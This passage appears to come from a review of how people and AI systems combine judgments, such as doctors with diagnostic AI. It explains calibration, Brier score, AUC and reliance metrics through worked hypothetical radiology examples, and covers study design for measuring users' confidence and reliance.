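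The other method starts with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true condition. The software combines this table with the AI's probability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The table averages over cases where the person was sure and cases where she wasn't, so it loses the same information. The method can also count evidence twice. Suppose an AI correctly estimates an 80% chance of illness from everything visible on a scan. A doctor looks at the same scan and says "ill", as she does for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The software multiplies the AI's odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 and arrives at 94%, but the chance is still 80% because the doctor saw nothing the AI had missed.

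In a test of this method on 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people, the best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best combined predictions. It did in a test on skin lesions when the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, and the AI had only the image. Combining predictions this way therefore works best when the person and the AI have different information.

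To recover what the person knows, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest either asking for several independent judgments of the same case or making the AI multicalibrated for the person's groups. They avoid relying on the simpler method of asking how sure she is, because people are typically bad at reporting their own confidence.

### Assigning each case to one of them

A system can also assign each case to either the person or the AI. In content moderation, for example, software often removes posts that clearly break the rules, and people judge the ambiguous ones. Ideally, a case would go to the person whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right.

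The AI's confidence alone is not enough to determine when that is. Suppose the doctor with 200 patients treats only those she is sure about, while the AI treats everyone with a score above 50%. If the hospital does as the moderators do and sends her the patients with the less certain score, 60%, she and the AI make 132 correct decisions. If it sends her the patients with a score of 80% instead, they make 145, because her doubts are most informative for those patients.

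Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, to assign cases perfectly, the software must identify exactly the cases in which the person is better than the AI. This gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more subtle, and eventually the software would need so much information about her judgment that it could make the decisions without her.

Software that assigns each case to either an AI or a doctor can't identify the cases she would judge better if she relies on information it lacks. Suppose the software can't distinguish between 100 patients, and the AI is right about 80% of them, whether or not the doctor knows them. She has known 30 of them for years and is right about 95% of those, but only 70% of the rest. Her average is 77.5%, so the software assigns all 100 to the AI. Sending her the 30 she knows would raise overall accuracy from 80% to 84.5%, but the software can't identify them.

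*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who decides which cases to hand over to an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choices. Both the user and the AI have only partial information. The user can distinguish only certain categories of case, and she hands over a category when the AI does better in it on average than she does. She therefore needs to know the AI's average performance in each category.

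Under these conditions, the AI that performs best alone isn't necessarily the best one to delegate to. If people never let a travel assistant book their business trips, its developer should make it as good as possible at personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for some simpler cases. In simulations, repeatedly retraining the AI on the cases that people handed over often worked well, but it didn't always find the best design. In high-stakes work, this specialisation is risky because the AI may be very poor at the cases nobody gives it, and users may later start giving it those cases.

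### Exchanging more than one percentage

A doctor and an AI could also take turns revising their probabilities after seeing each other's. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that this can succeed if both are *conversation-calibrated*. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) defines the term as being calibrated for each value of the other party's previous prediction. For example, among patients to whom the AI gives a 70% chance of illness just after the doctor has said 40%, 70% should be ill.

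If both parties meet this condition over a long enough series of cases, then in all but a fraction δ of them they come to within ε of each other in at most

1 / (ε² × δ)

rounds. In those cases, their final predictions also have a lower average squared error than either party's initial ones. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because being calibrated given the other's prediction requires exactly the knowledge of joint behaviour that their theorem leaves out.

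The guarantee allows up to 1 / (0.1² × 0.1), or 1,000, rounds for a doctor and an AI to come within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases, though they might agree much sooner. A developer can use past data to adjust the AI's side of the exchange, as in the card game. But the doctor would also have to stay calibrated after hearing each of the AI's predictions, and in many of the experiments so far, people became overconfident after hearing just one.

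## Measuring whether users' confidence matches joint accuracy

To find out whether users are as confident as they should be, researchers need to know what each user decided, how likely the user thought that decision was to be right, and whether it was right.

### A test procedure

For each case, the researchers take these steps:

1. Show the user the case without the AI's advice, and record her decision and her self-confidence.
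2. Show her the advice, with the AI confidence if the interface displays it.
3. Record the joint decision.
4. Ask how likely that decision is to be right, as a percentage. This is her joint confidence.
5. Compare the decision with the truth, taken from a source that is independent of both her and the AI.

The answer in step 4 has to be a probability, because researchers can't compare a rating of 6 out of 7 with joint accuracy. When a question has two possible answers, the scale should run from 50% to 100%, because someone who thinks her answer has a 40% chance of being right should switch to the other one. If users can decline a case or refer it to a colleague, the researchers should report how often this happens. Otherwise an interface could seem to improve accuracy merely by making users decline the hard cases.

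The results mean little without comparisons. One group should work without the AI throughout, because practice, tiredness or a second look at a case can change people's answers even without advice. Another group should use the same AI through a plainer interface, perhaps one that displays only its answer, so that researchers can tell whether an effect comes from the design or simply from having the AI's answers. Researchers should assign participants to these groups at random. They should also compare users' accuracy with the AI's own accuracy on the same cases to see whether the users add anything.

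Step 1 makes the test somewhat artificial, since many real systems show their output immediately and a user who has already committed to an answer may stick to it. Researchers can check for this by showing some users the advice from the start.

It also helps to end the test with some cases that users judge without the AI's advice. Koch points out that two people can produce identical work with an AI yet differ greatly in how well they understand it, and so in how well they can catch errors or manage without help. Li and colleagues' experiment on self-confidence ended with such a stage.

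### One hundred joint decisions

A small invented data set is enough to show how the main measures work. A radiologist makes 100 joint decisions and uses three levels of confidence:

| Joint confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Her average confidence is 83.5% and her joint accuracy is 73%. The 10.5-point difference is her *mean overconfidence*, which is Martin's net confidence.

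A *calibration curve* plots the share of decisions that are correct against the user's stated confidence. A calibrated user's points all lie on the diagonal. This radiologist's curve starts on the diagonal at 60% and falls further below it as her confidence rises, so she is increasingly overconfident above 60%. If an error does ten times as much harm as a check, she should check every decision that is less than 90% likely to be right. Going by her stated confidence, she will check the 50 decisions she is less sure about and skip the other 50, which contain 10 of her 27 errors.

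*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction and weighting each level by its number of decisions:

ECE = 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.105.

Her ECE equals her mean overconfidence only because she was not underconfident at any confidence level. If she had been right in 16 of the 20 cases at 60% confidence, her mean overconfidence would fall to 6.5 points, but her ECE would rise to 0.145.

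Real users also say 71% or 88%, so researchers have to group their answers into ranges, called *bins*, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) describes two common methods, which make the bins equally wide or give each the same number of answers. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that too few bins can make the error look too small. For example, if a user is right 90% of the time both when she says 80% and when she says 100%, a single bin covering both can show no error.

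With too many bins, each contains so few decisions that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated user says 80% ten times, their accuracy on those decisions will differ from 80% by nearly ten points on average. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated user who made the radiologist's 100 decisions at the same levels of confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.047, which is a fairer benchmark than zero for her 0.105. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of observations.

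People also tend to round their confidence to multiples of 5 or 10, so whether a bin includes its upper or lower boundary can move many answers into a different bin. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* calculates its results both ways and averages them.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so a decision made with 95% confidence counts as 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The radiologist's score is 0.205, and lower is better. The score separates into three terms:

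Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

*Uncertainty* depends only on how often she is right. With an accuracy of 73%, it is

0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971.

*Resolution* measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence differs from her overall accuracy, so a high value is good:

0.20 × (0.60 − 0.73)² + 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.73)² + 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.73)² = 0.0061.

*Reliability*, despite its name, is a measure of error. It is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy:

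0.20 × 0² + 0.30 × 0.10² + 0.50 × 0.15² = 0.01425.

Together, 0.1971 − 0.0061 + 0.01425 gives 0.205.

Uncertainty is also the score someone would get by stating the overall rate every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats it as a benchmark that a useful forecast should beat, which requires resolution to exceed reliability. The radiologist fails this test, because her 0.205 is slightly worse than the 0.197 she would have scored by saying 73% about every decision.

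But then nobody would have known which cases to check. A colleague with time to recheck 20 of her decisions could choose the 20 she made with 60% confidence, which contain eight errors, whereas 20 chosen at random would contain between five and six. A colleague who knew her record could do better still by treating her 80% as 70% and her 95% as 80%, which removes the reliability term and lowers the score to 0.191.

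Correcting reported confidence after the fact works less well for a person than for an AI. A hospital can adjust a radiologist's reported 95% confidence in its records, but she will still feel 95% sure when she decides whether to order another scan.

Papers also differ in which probability they score. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged how likely a white blood cell was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Resolution in that paper measures how well the probabilities separate blasts from other cells, so someone who was completely certain and wrong every time would get the maximum, 0.25. If the researchers had scored confidence in the decision instead, that person's resolution would be zero, because their confidence would not separate right decisions from wrong ones. With two possible answers, the total Brier score is the same either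 way.

### The area under the curve

The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the measure of discrimination used in the earlier examples, which compares every correct decision with every wrong one. A pair counts as 1 if the correct decision has the higher confidence, as one half if the two are equal, and as 0 otherwise. The radiologist's 73 correct and 27 wrong decisions make 1,971 pairs. Her confidence is higher for the correct decision in 848 of them and equal in 685, so

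AUC = (848 + 0.5 × 685) / 1,971 ≈ 0.60.

Her result is not far above chance (0.50) and close to the average of 0.62 that Fernandes and colleagues found for people answering law school problems with AI.

*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* describes an equivalent calculation, which produces the curve in the name. Researchers choose a confidence cut-off and work out what share of the correct decisions and what share of the wrong ones were made with at least that much confidence. At a cut-off of 95%, the shares are 55% of the correct decisions and 37% of the wrong ones. Plotting the two shares against each other for every cut-off gives the curve.

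AUC uses only the order of the confidence ratings, so it would stay the same if a user took ten points off all of them. But as *The future of metacognition research* notes, it still depends on how well people do the task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) confirmed this with data from hundreds of participants, in which AUC rose strongly as tasks became easier. A good AI in effect makes a task easier, so AUC may rise when people start using one even if they are no better at judging their own decisions.

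Rahnev found that dividing a measure by its expected value given a person's accuracy removes most of this dependence on accuracy. One such ratio divides meta-d′, the measure of discrimination from the study of human and AI guidance, by d′, which measures performance on the task. But the ratio was unstable when Rahnev compared the same people's results on different days. Its reliability was only 0.23 with 100 judgments a day and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Plain AUC is more relevant for deciding which cases to recheck, because the reason confidence separates right from wrong doesn't matter for that purpose. The correction matters when a developer claims that an interface has made users better at judging their own accuracy.

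### Why one number isn't enough

The table shows four ways of stating confidence in the same 100 decisions. The last row shows the doctor from the beginning, who stated 99% confidence in every correct diagnosis and 90% in every wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Mean overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80% or 95%, as above | 10.5 points | 0.105 | 0.205 | 0.60 |
| 73% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.50 |
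| Corrected to 60%, 70% or 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.60 |
| 99% if right, 90% if wrong | 23.6 points | 0.250 | 0.219 | 1.00 |

The last row has a perfect AUC but the worst result on every other measure. The useless 73% does as well on calibration error as the corrected figures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a reader can't tell from a single total whether a user needs to be less confident in general or better at telling her good decisions from her bad ones. A study should therefore report calibration and discrimination separately.

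Calibration and resolution together may not show which of two systems is better for a particular decision. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example, restated here with 600 patients, half of them ill. System A gives 100 patients a 0% chance of illness, 400 a 50% chance and 100 a 100% chance. System B gives 300 patients a 21% chance and the other 300 a 79% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same resolution. If treating a healthy patient is as harmful as missing an ill one, the best use of A leads to 200 wrong decisions and the best use of B leads to about 127.

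Now suppose a missed illness is three times as harmful as a needless treatment, so doctors should treat anyone whose chance of illness is above 25%. With A, they treat 200 healthy patients and miss no sick ones, for 200 units of harm. With B, they treat 63 healthy patients and miss 63 sick ones, for about 254 units, so A is now the better system. Researchers who know roughly how much harm each error does should therefore also calculate the harm that would result if users acted on their stated confidence.

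### Testing an interface

An interface that makes people surer should make them more accurate to match. To test this, researchers can calculate

unearned confidence = change in joint confidence − change in joint accuracy.

Imagine that a developer compares a plain interface with a polished one that adds fluent explanations:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
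| Joint confidence | 76% | 88% |
| Joint accuracy | 73% | 74% |
| Mean overconfidence | 3 points | 14 points |

Users were much more satisfied with the polished interface and slightly more accurate with it. But their confidence rose 12 points while their accuracy rose only one, so 11 points of the increase in confidence were unjustified. If an error does five times as much harm as a check, users should check any decision they are less than 80% confident in. A typical user of the plain interface would check her decisions, losing 1 unit on each. A typical user of the polished one would not, and would lose 0.26 × 5, or 1.3 units, per decision on average, despite her extra point of accuracy.

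Unearned confidence can improve calibration when users start out underconfident. If users were 75% sure and right 85% of the time, and a new interface made them 84% sure and right 86% of the time, eight points of the increase in confidence would be unearned, but their calibration would be much better. Zero unearned confidence doesn't prove that users are well calibrated, because they may be just as overconfident with both interfaces, as people were with and without AI in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues. Researchers should therefore report overconfidence under each interface as well as the change. They should also report the AUC for each, since an interface can leave average confidence and accuracy unchanged while making users equally sure of every answer.

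### How many decisions are enough?

The radiologist was right in 40 of the 50 cases in which she felt 95% sure. The 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy in such cases is about 67% to 89%, so she is almost certainly overconfident at that level. She was right in 21 of the 30 cases in which she felt 80% sure. The interval there is 52% to 83%, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance. Confidence intervals can also be computed for an overall calibration error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) develops one for a version of the error based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy.

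Comparing two interfaces takes far more data. With 100 decisions for each and an accuracy of about 73%, the measured difference in accuracy could be off by 12 points in either direction. Narrowing that to two points would take nearly 3,800 decisions with each interface. Average confidence varies much less. If users' ratings were spread like the radiologist's, 100 decisions per interface would be enough to estimate the change in confidence to within about four points. A small study can therefore easily detect that an interface made users more confident, but has little chance of detecting whether it made them more accurate. A report of "no significant change in accuracy" from such a study isn't good evidence that the extra confidence was unjustified.

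Having the same people judge the same cases with both interfaces reduces noise, provided they have time to forget the cases in between, as they did in the dental study. Researchers also have to avoid treating every decision as independent evidence. If twenty radiologists each read the same 50 scans, they make 1,000 decisions, but all twenty can misread the same misleading scan.

Measuring an individual's discrimination also takes many decisions. Rahnev calculated people's scores separately from their odd-numbered and even-numbered judgments. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 on average with samples of 100 judgments, but at only 0.42 with samples of 50, so Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgments per person.

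Few hospitals can ask every doctor for that many, but combining everyone's decisions instead can show discrimination that no individual doctor has. Suppose one doctor is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Neither doctor's confidence distinguishes her right decisions from her wrong ones, so each has an AUC of 0.50. If each makes 100 decisions, the AUC for all 200 is 0.75, because it mostly reflects the difference between the two doctors. Researchers should calculate AUC for each person first and then average.

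### Averages that hide the problem

The radiologist's overconfidence of 10.5 points could come mostly from cases where the AI was wrong. Perhaps the AI was wrong in 15 of her 100 cases, and she was right in only three of those, with an average confidence of 80%. She would then be overconfident by 60 points in those cases and by about two points in the other 85.

These figures show where the harm occurs, but they don't prove that the user should have been less confident. Even a perfectly calibrated user will look overconfident if researchers select the cases in which her adviser misled her. A fairer comparison uses groups she could have recognised at the time, such as children or patients with dense breast tissue.

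Grouping people by their scores is misleading for a similar reason. Someone who has an unlucky day gets a low score without necessarily lowering her estimate, so the bottom group will contain many people who overestimated by accident. This can make weaker participants look worse at judging themselves, as in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, where the 110 lowest scorers overestimated their results by about 4.5 problems and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. When the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this kind of luck, they found no sign of that pattern among people using AI. To compare strong and weak users, researchers can sort them by their results on a different set of cases.

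### When the truth is late or incomplete

If outcomes take years to learn, researchers can test users on old cases whose outcomes are known. The AI's training data must not include these cases, or the AI will look more accurate than it is.

A more serious problem is that people's confidence can determine whether anyone finds out if they were right. Suppose the hospital learns the answer only when the radiologist orders another test, and she orders one for every decision except those she is 95% sure about. Its records will contain 50 decisions, with an average confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 66%. The hospital will conclude that she is overconfident by six points and miss the 15-point gap among her most confident decisions. It could also underestimate her accuracy if it heard about her confident decisions only when patients came back with complications. The remedy is to follow up a random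 sample of the confident decisions as well. If the hospital investigates ten of the 50 confident decisions, it should count each of them five times.

The ground truth must also be independent of the AI. If the "true" diagnosis comes from doctors who saw the AI's output, joint decisions that copied its errors may count as correct. A panel of experts that sets the ground truth should therefore not see the AI's output.

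Experts also disagree, so researchers have to decide how to handle disputed cases. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used only images on which three specialists had agreed. This makes the reference answers more dependable but excludes the cases where users have the most reason to be unsure. If researchers instead keep disputed cases and use the majority opinion as the answer, a user who makes the same mistake as the majority is counted as right.

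### Rare disasters

If an error is catastrophic, even one in 1,000 decisions may be too many, and ordinary tests can't detect a rate that low. A crew that makes 1,000 decisions without an error might still have a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without an error.

Overconfidence at this level also barely changes the usual scores. A pilot who is 99.9% sure but right only 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as she expects, yet her overconfidence adds just 0.00008 to her Brier score. If an error does 500 times as much harm as a check, she skips the check because she expects it to prevent only half as much harm as it does, when it would actually prevent five times as much. In such work, the number of errors among the most confident decisions is more informative than any average.

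Simulators let researchers present AI failures much more often than they occur in reality, but this can make well-calibrated users look overconfident. Say a user is right in 98% of cases when the AI is right and in 50% when it is wrong. If the AI fails in 2% of real cases, she is right 97% of the time at work. In a test where it fails in 30% of cases, she is right only 84% of the time, so confidence that is well calibrated for her job looks 13 points too high. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each type of case by how often it really occurs. Changes in behaviour are harder to correct for, and a user who meets an AI error every few minutes will probably become more suspicious than she would be at work.

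### When the question changes the answer

Asking people how sure they are can affect what they decide. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, briefly showed students two squares and asked which contained more dots. In one experiment, students who simply chose left or right were correct 79.2% of the time. When they gave their choice and confidence together, by picking "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" or "definitely right", they were correct 71.3% of the time. When they chose first and gave their confidence afterwards, they were correct 79.8% of the time. In the procedure above, users therefore give their confidence only after each decision.

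The wording of the confidence question may also affect performance. In an earlier paper, *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), Double and Birney found that the word "confident" affected performance even in a rating that had nothing to do with the task. The effect disappeared when they removed the word from ordinary confidence questions. "How likely is it that your decision is correct?" is probably a safer question than "How confident are you?"

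Neither precaution rules out every effect. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that their confidence question encouraged guessing, because fewer people declined to answer in the experiment that included it. Researchers can test whether the question changes decisions by leaving it out for a random group of users and comparing their decisions with everyone else's.

### Rewarding honest answers

Users may have reasons to misstate their confidence, such as wanting to seem decisive. A *scoring rule* pays or penalises people according to their stated probability and what turns out to be true, and a *proper* rule gives the best expected result to those who report what they believe. The Brier score is proper. If a user thinks her decision is 80% likely to be right and reports a probability *q*, her expected penalty is

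0.8 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.2 × *q*² = 0.16 + (*q* − 0.8)²,

which is smallest when *q* is 0.8. Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were simply the distance between *q* and the outcome, she would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 80% and only 0.20 by reporting 100%, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

People don't always respond as the mathematics predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a version of the Brier rule in which a report determines the chance of winning $8. They told students the probability that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, then asked them to report it. The table shows the chances of winning when the true probability of red is 80%.

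| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Reporting truthfully gives the best overall chance of winning, but only by a small margin. Reporting 70% instead of the truth lowers that chance by one percentage point, but raises the chance of winning if the less likely urn turns up from 36% to 51%, which may appeal to people who want some protection against that outcome. Students who saw figures like these frequently gave false reports, typically closer to 50% than the truth was. Students who didn't see them gave substantially fewer false reports, with no systematic bias.

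In a test of an AI system, this kind of caution would hide overconfidence. A user who feels 95% sure, reports 85% to be safe and is right 85% of the time will look calibrated, but she may still skip a check that is safe to skip only with a 95% chance of being right. It is probably better to tell users that honest answers give them the best chance of a reward, and to explain the formula only to those who ask. Simply asking, without payment, may even be enough. 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes how Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that elaborate incentive schemes didn't always produce better data online than simply asking.

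Scoring people with a rule that rewards honesty also doesn't teach them how confident to be. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two urban areas had the larger population, and how confident they were. Some learned after each question whether they were right. Others also received a score from a proper-style rule designed to be easy to understand, and a summary of their overconfidence or underconfidence after each block of questions. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

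The blood cell experiment had a similar result. Participants made 100 judgments with immediate feedback, and twice saw what their Brier score would have earned them. They then saw an AI's predictions for another 100 cells, and finally took a test with a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score. Only the group that saw the AI's overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These participants seem to have learned mainly to be less certain overall, because they became no better than the other groups at telling which cells they should be more certain about.

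Feedback can still help, however. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence. Participants in *Learning to Trust* used immediate feedback to correct for an AI's skewed confidence. According to Martin and Mandel, the training methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with experienced instructors, which would be hard to provide for everyone who uses an AI system.

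## Measuring whether users follow the AI in the right cases

A radiologist who is 75% sure of every decision she makes with an AI, and is right 75% of the time, is well calibrated. But she might have been right 85% of the time if she had followed the AI in different cases. To find out, researchers have to look at which advice she followed and whether she should have followed it.

### What trust ratings and agreement rates leave out

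Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI or rely on it, but the answers are only loosely related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on an AI more tended to follow its recommendations more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People with higher ratings also made less use of the evidence behind the AI's answers, so a high rating may partly mean that someone isn't checking the answers.

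Trust and behaviour can also change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which an AI's errors lowered people's trust ratings more than their reliance on it. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust in an AI after an error might therefore overestimate how much more careful they had become.

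The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It measures behaviour, but it counts agreement with good and bad advice alike, and it includes cases where the user would have given the same answer without the advice.

### Eight ways a decision can go

Suppose a radiologist judges 100 X-rays alone, sees the AI's advice on each and then makes a joint decision. Each X-ray has two possible answers. Her first judgment is right on 70 of them, and the AI's advice is right on 80. Her first judgment, the advice and the joint decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

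The table uses two sets of labels. One follows the traditional definition, under which reliance is appropriate when a user follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the other set in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and it also takes account of the user's first judgment.

| First judgment | AI's advice | Joint decision | Cases | Traditional label | Schemmer's label |
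|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
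| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

Her joint accuracy is 75% and her agreement rate is 81%. She and the AI initially disagreed about 30 X-rays, and she switched to its answer on 11 of them. Her joint accuracy would have been 81% if all 11 switches had been to right answers, and 61% if ten had been to wrong ones. Her agreement rate would have been 81% in both cases, so it is a very poor measure of how well she chose when to switch.

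### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use only the four combinations in which the user's first judgment differs from the AI's advice, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one the final decision rests on. They calculate two rates from these four combinations.

*Relative AI reliance* is how often the user switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI is right:

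8 / (8 + 12) = 40%.

*Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI is wrong:

7 / (7 + 3) = 70%.

These rates can lead to the opposite conclusion from the traditional one. By the traditional definition, the radiologist followed 13 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice and rejected only 12 of the 80 pieces of right advice, so she seems to rely on the AI far too much. But in ten of those 13 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. She changed only three right answers to match wrong advice, while she kept 12 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. Making her more sceptical would probably make her less accurate, since she would have been right 80% of the time by following the AI every time.

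Schemmer and colleagues don't set a target for either rate. They call reliance appropriate if it makes joint accuracy higher than both the user's and the AI's accuracy alone. In this example,

joint accuracy = 0.60 + 0.20 × relative AI reliance + 0.10 × relative self-reliance.

If her relative self-reliance stayed at 70%, she would need a relative AI reliance above 65% to beat the AI.

The two rates have to be read together, because a user who never changes her mind has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and one who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 100%. If a user switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, her two rates add up to 100%. Only a higher sum suggests that she can tell good advice from bad.

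Schemmer and colleagues asked people to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about half of them. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. The researchers took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but people seem to have mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. A second group, which also saw explanations, had a relative AI reliance of 38.9%, yet its average trust rating was almost identical (4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45).

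Merging the rates into one score hides this kind of problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to improve such a score.

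Leaving out the confirmed answers also hides the errors that the user and the AI share. The ten X-rays that the radiologist and the AI both misread don't affect either rate, but they may be the most dangerous of the 100. Agreement gives her a good reason to feel surer, so she is unlikely to order the test that would reveal the mistake. Researchers who report the two rates should also report the number of shared errors and how confident the user was in those answers.

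### Three definitions, mostly tested on novices

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten used the traditional definition and ten used Schemmer's. The other two used a definition from Cabitza and colleagues, based on whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental. It labels all eight combinations, including the one where the AI confirms a mistake. However, its terms can be confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" is its label for cases where someone drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one.

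This disagreement over definitions makes results hard to compare. The radiologist's over-reliance is 65% if it means following wrong advice (13 of 20 cases), and 30% if it means abandoning a right answer for wrong advice (3 of 10). A formula in the review's appendix divides the same three cases by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 10%. If one paper reports a five-point drop in over-reliance and another reports a ten-point drop, the design in the first paper may still have helped more.

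The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. A novice rarely has information about a case that the AI lacks, so she has little reason to override it except a hunch. A radiologist may have examined the patient or seen an earlier scan. She could be much better than a novice at spotting wrong advice, or she could be so sure of herself that she ignores good advice. The existing studies don't show which is more likely.

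Seven of the studies also used a simulated AI, whose errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real one's. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they show little about how it develops over months of use.

### Good bets that lose

Both the traditional rates and Schemmer's depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which users can't know when they decide. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of scans of a certain kind, a radiologist is right about 60%, and nothing on a scan shows which of them is mistaken. When they disagree, she should follow the AI. Each time its advice is wrong, researchers will record over-reliance, even though she made the best decision she could.

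*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure the second. It starts from an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first judgment and the AI's advice, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information. She can only choose between the user's answer and the AI's, and she will sometimes choose the wrong one.

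In a hypothetical example, a radiologist and an AI agree on 60 of 100 scans, and 57 of those answers are right. They disagree on 20 routine scans, where the AI is right 18 times, and on 20 scans of patients who have had chest surgery, where the radiologist is right 15 times. She follows the AI in 24 of the 40 disagreements, and their joint accuracy is 78%.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
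| Baseline | Accuracy from always using the AI's answer or always using the user's, whichever is better | 0.80 |
| Rational benchmark | Accuracy of the ideal decision-maker | 0.90 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Best accuracy possible for someone who follows the AI as often as this user does | 0.88 |
| Observed performance | The user's joint accuracy | 0.78 |

The baseline is the AI's accuracy, because the radiologist's is lower, at 74%. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the 20 routine scans and the radiologist on the 20 surgical ones. Someone who had to follow the AI on 24 scans would do best to choose the 20 routine scans and four surgical ones, and would get two fewer right answers on average than the ideal decision-maker.

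The most that anyone can gain by combining the two sets of answers is 0.90 − 0.80, or 0.10. Guo and colleagues express the user's losses as shares of that gain. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom:

(0.90 − 0.88) / 0.10 = 0.2.

*Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases:

(0.88 − 0.78) / 0.10 = 1.0.

Discrimination here means distinguishing cases where the AI is the better judge from cases where the user is. The losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline.

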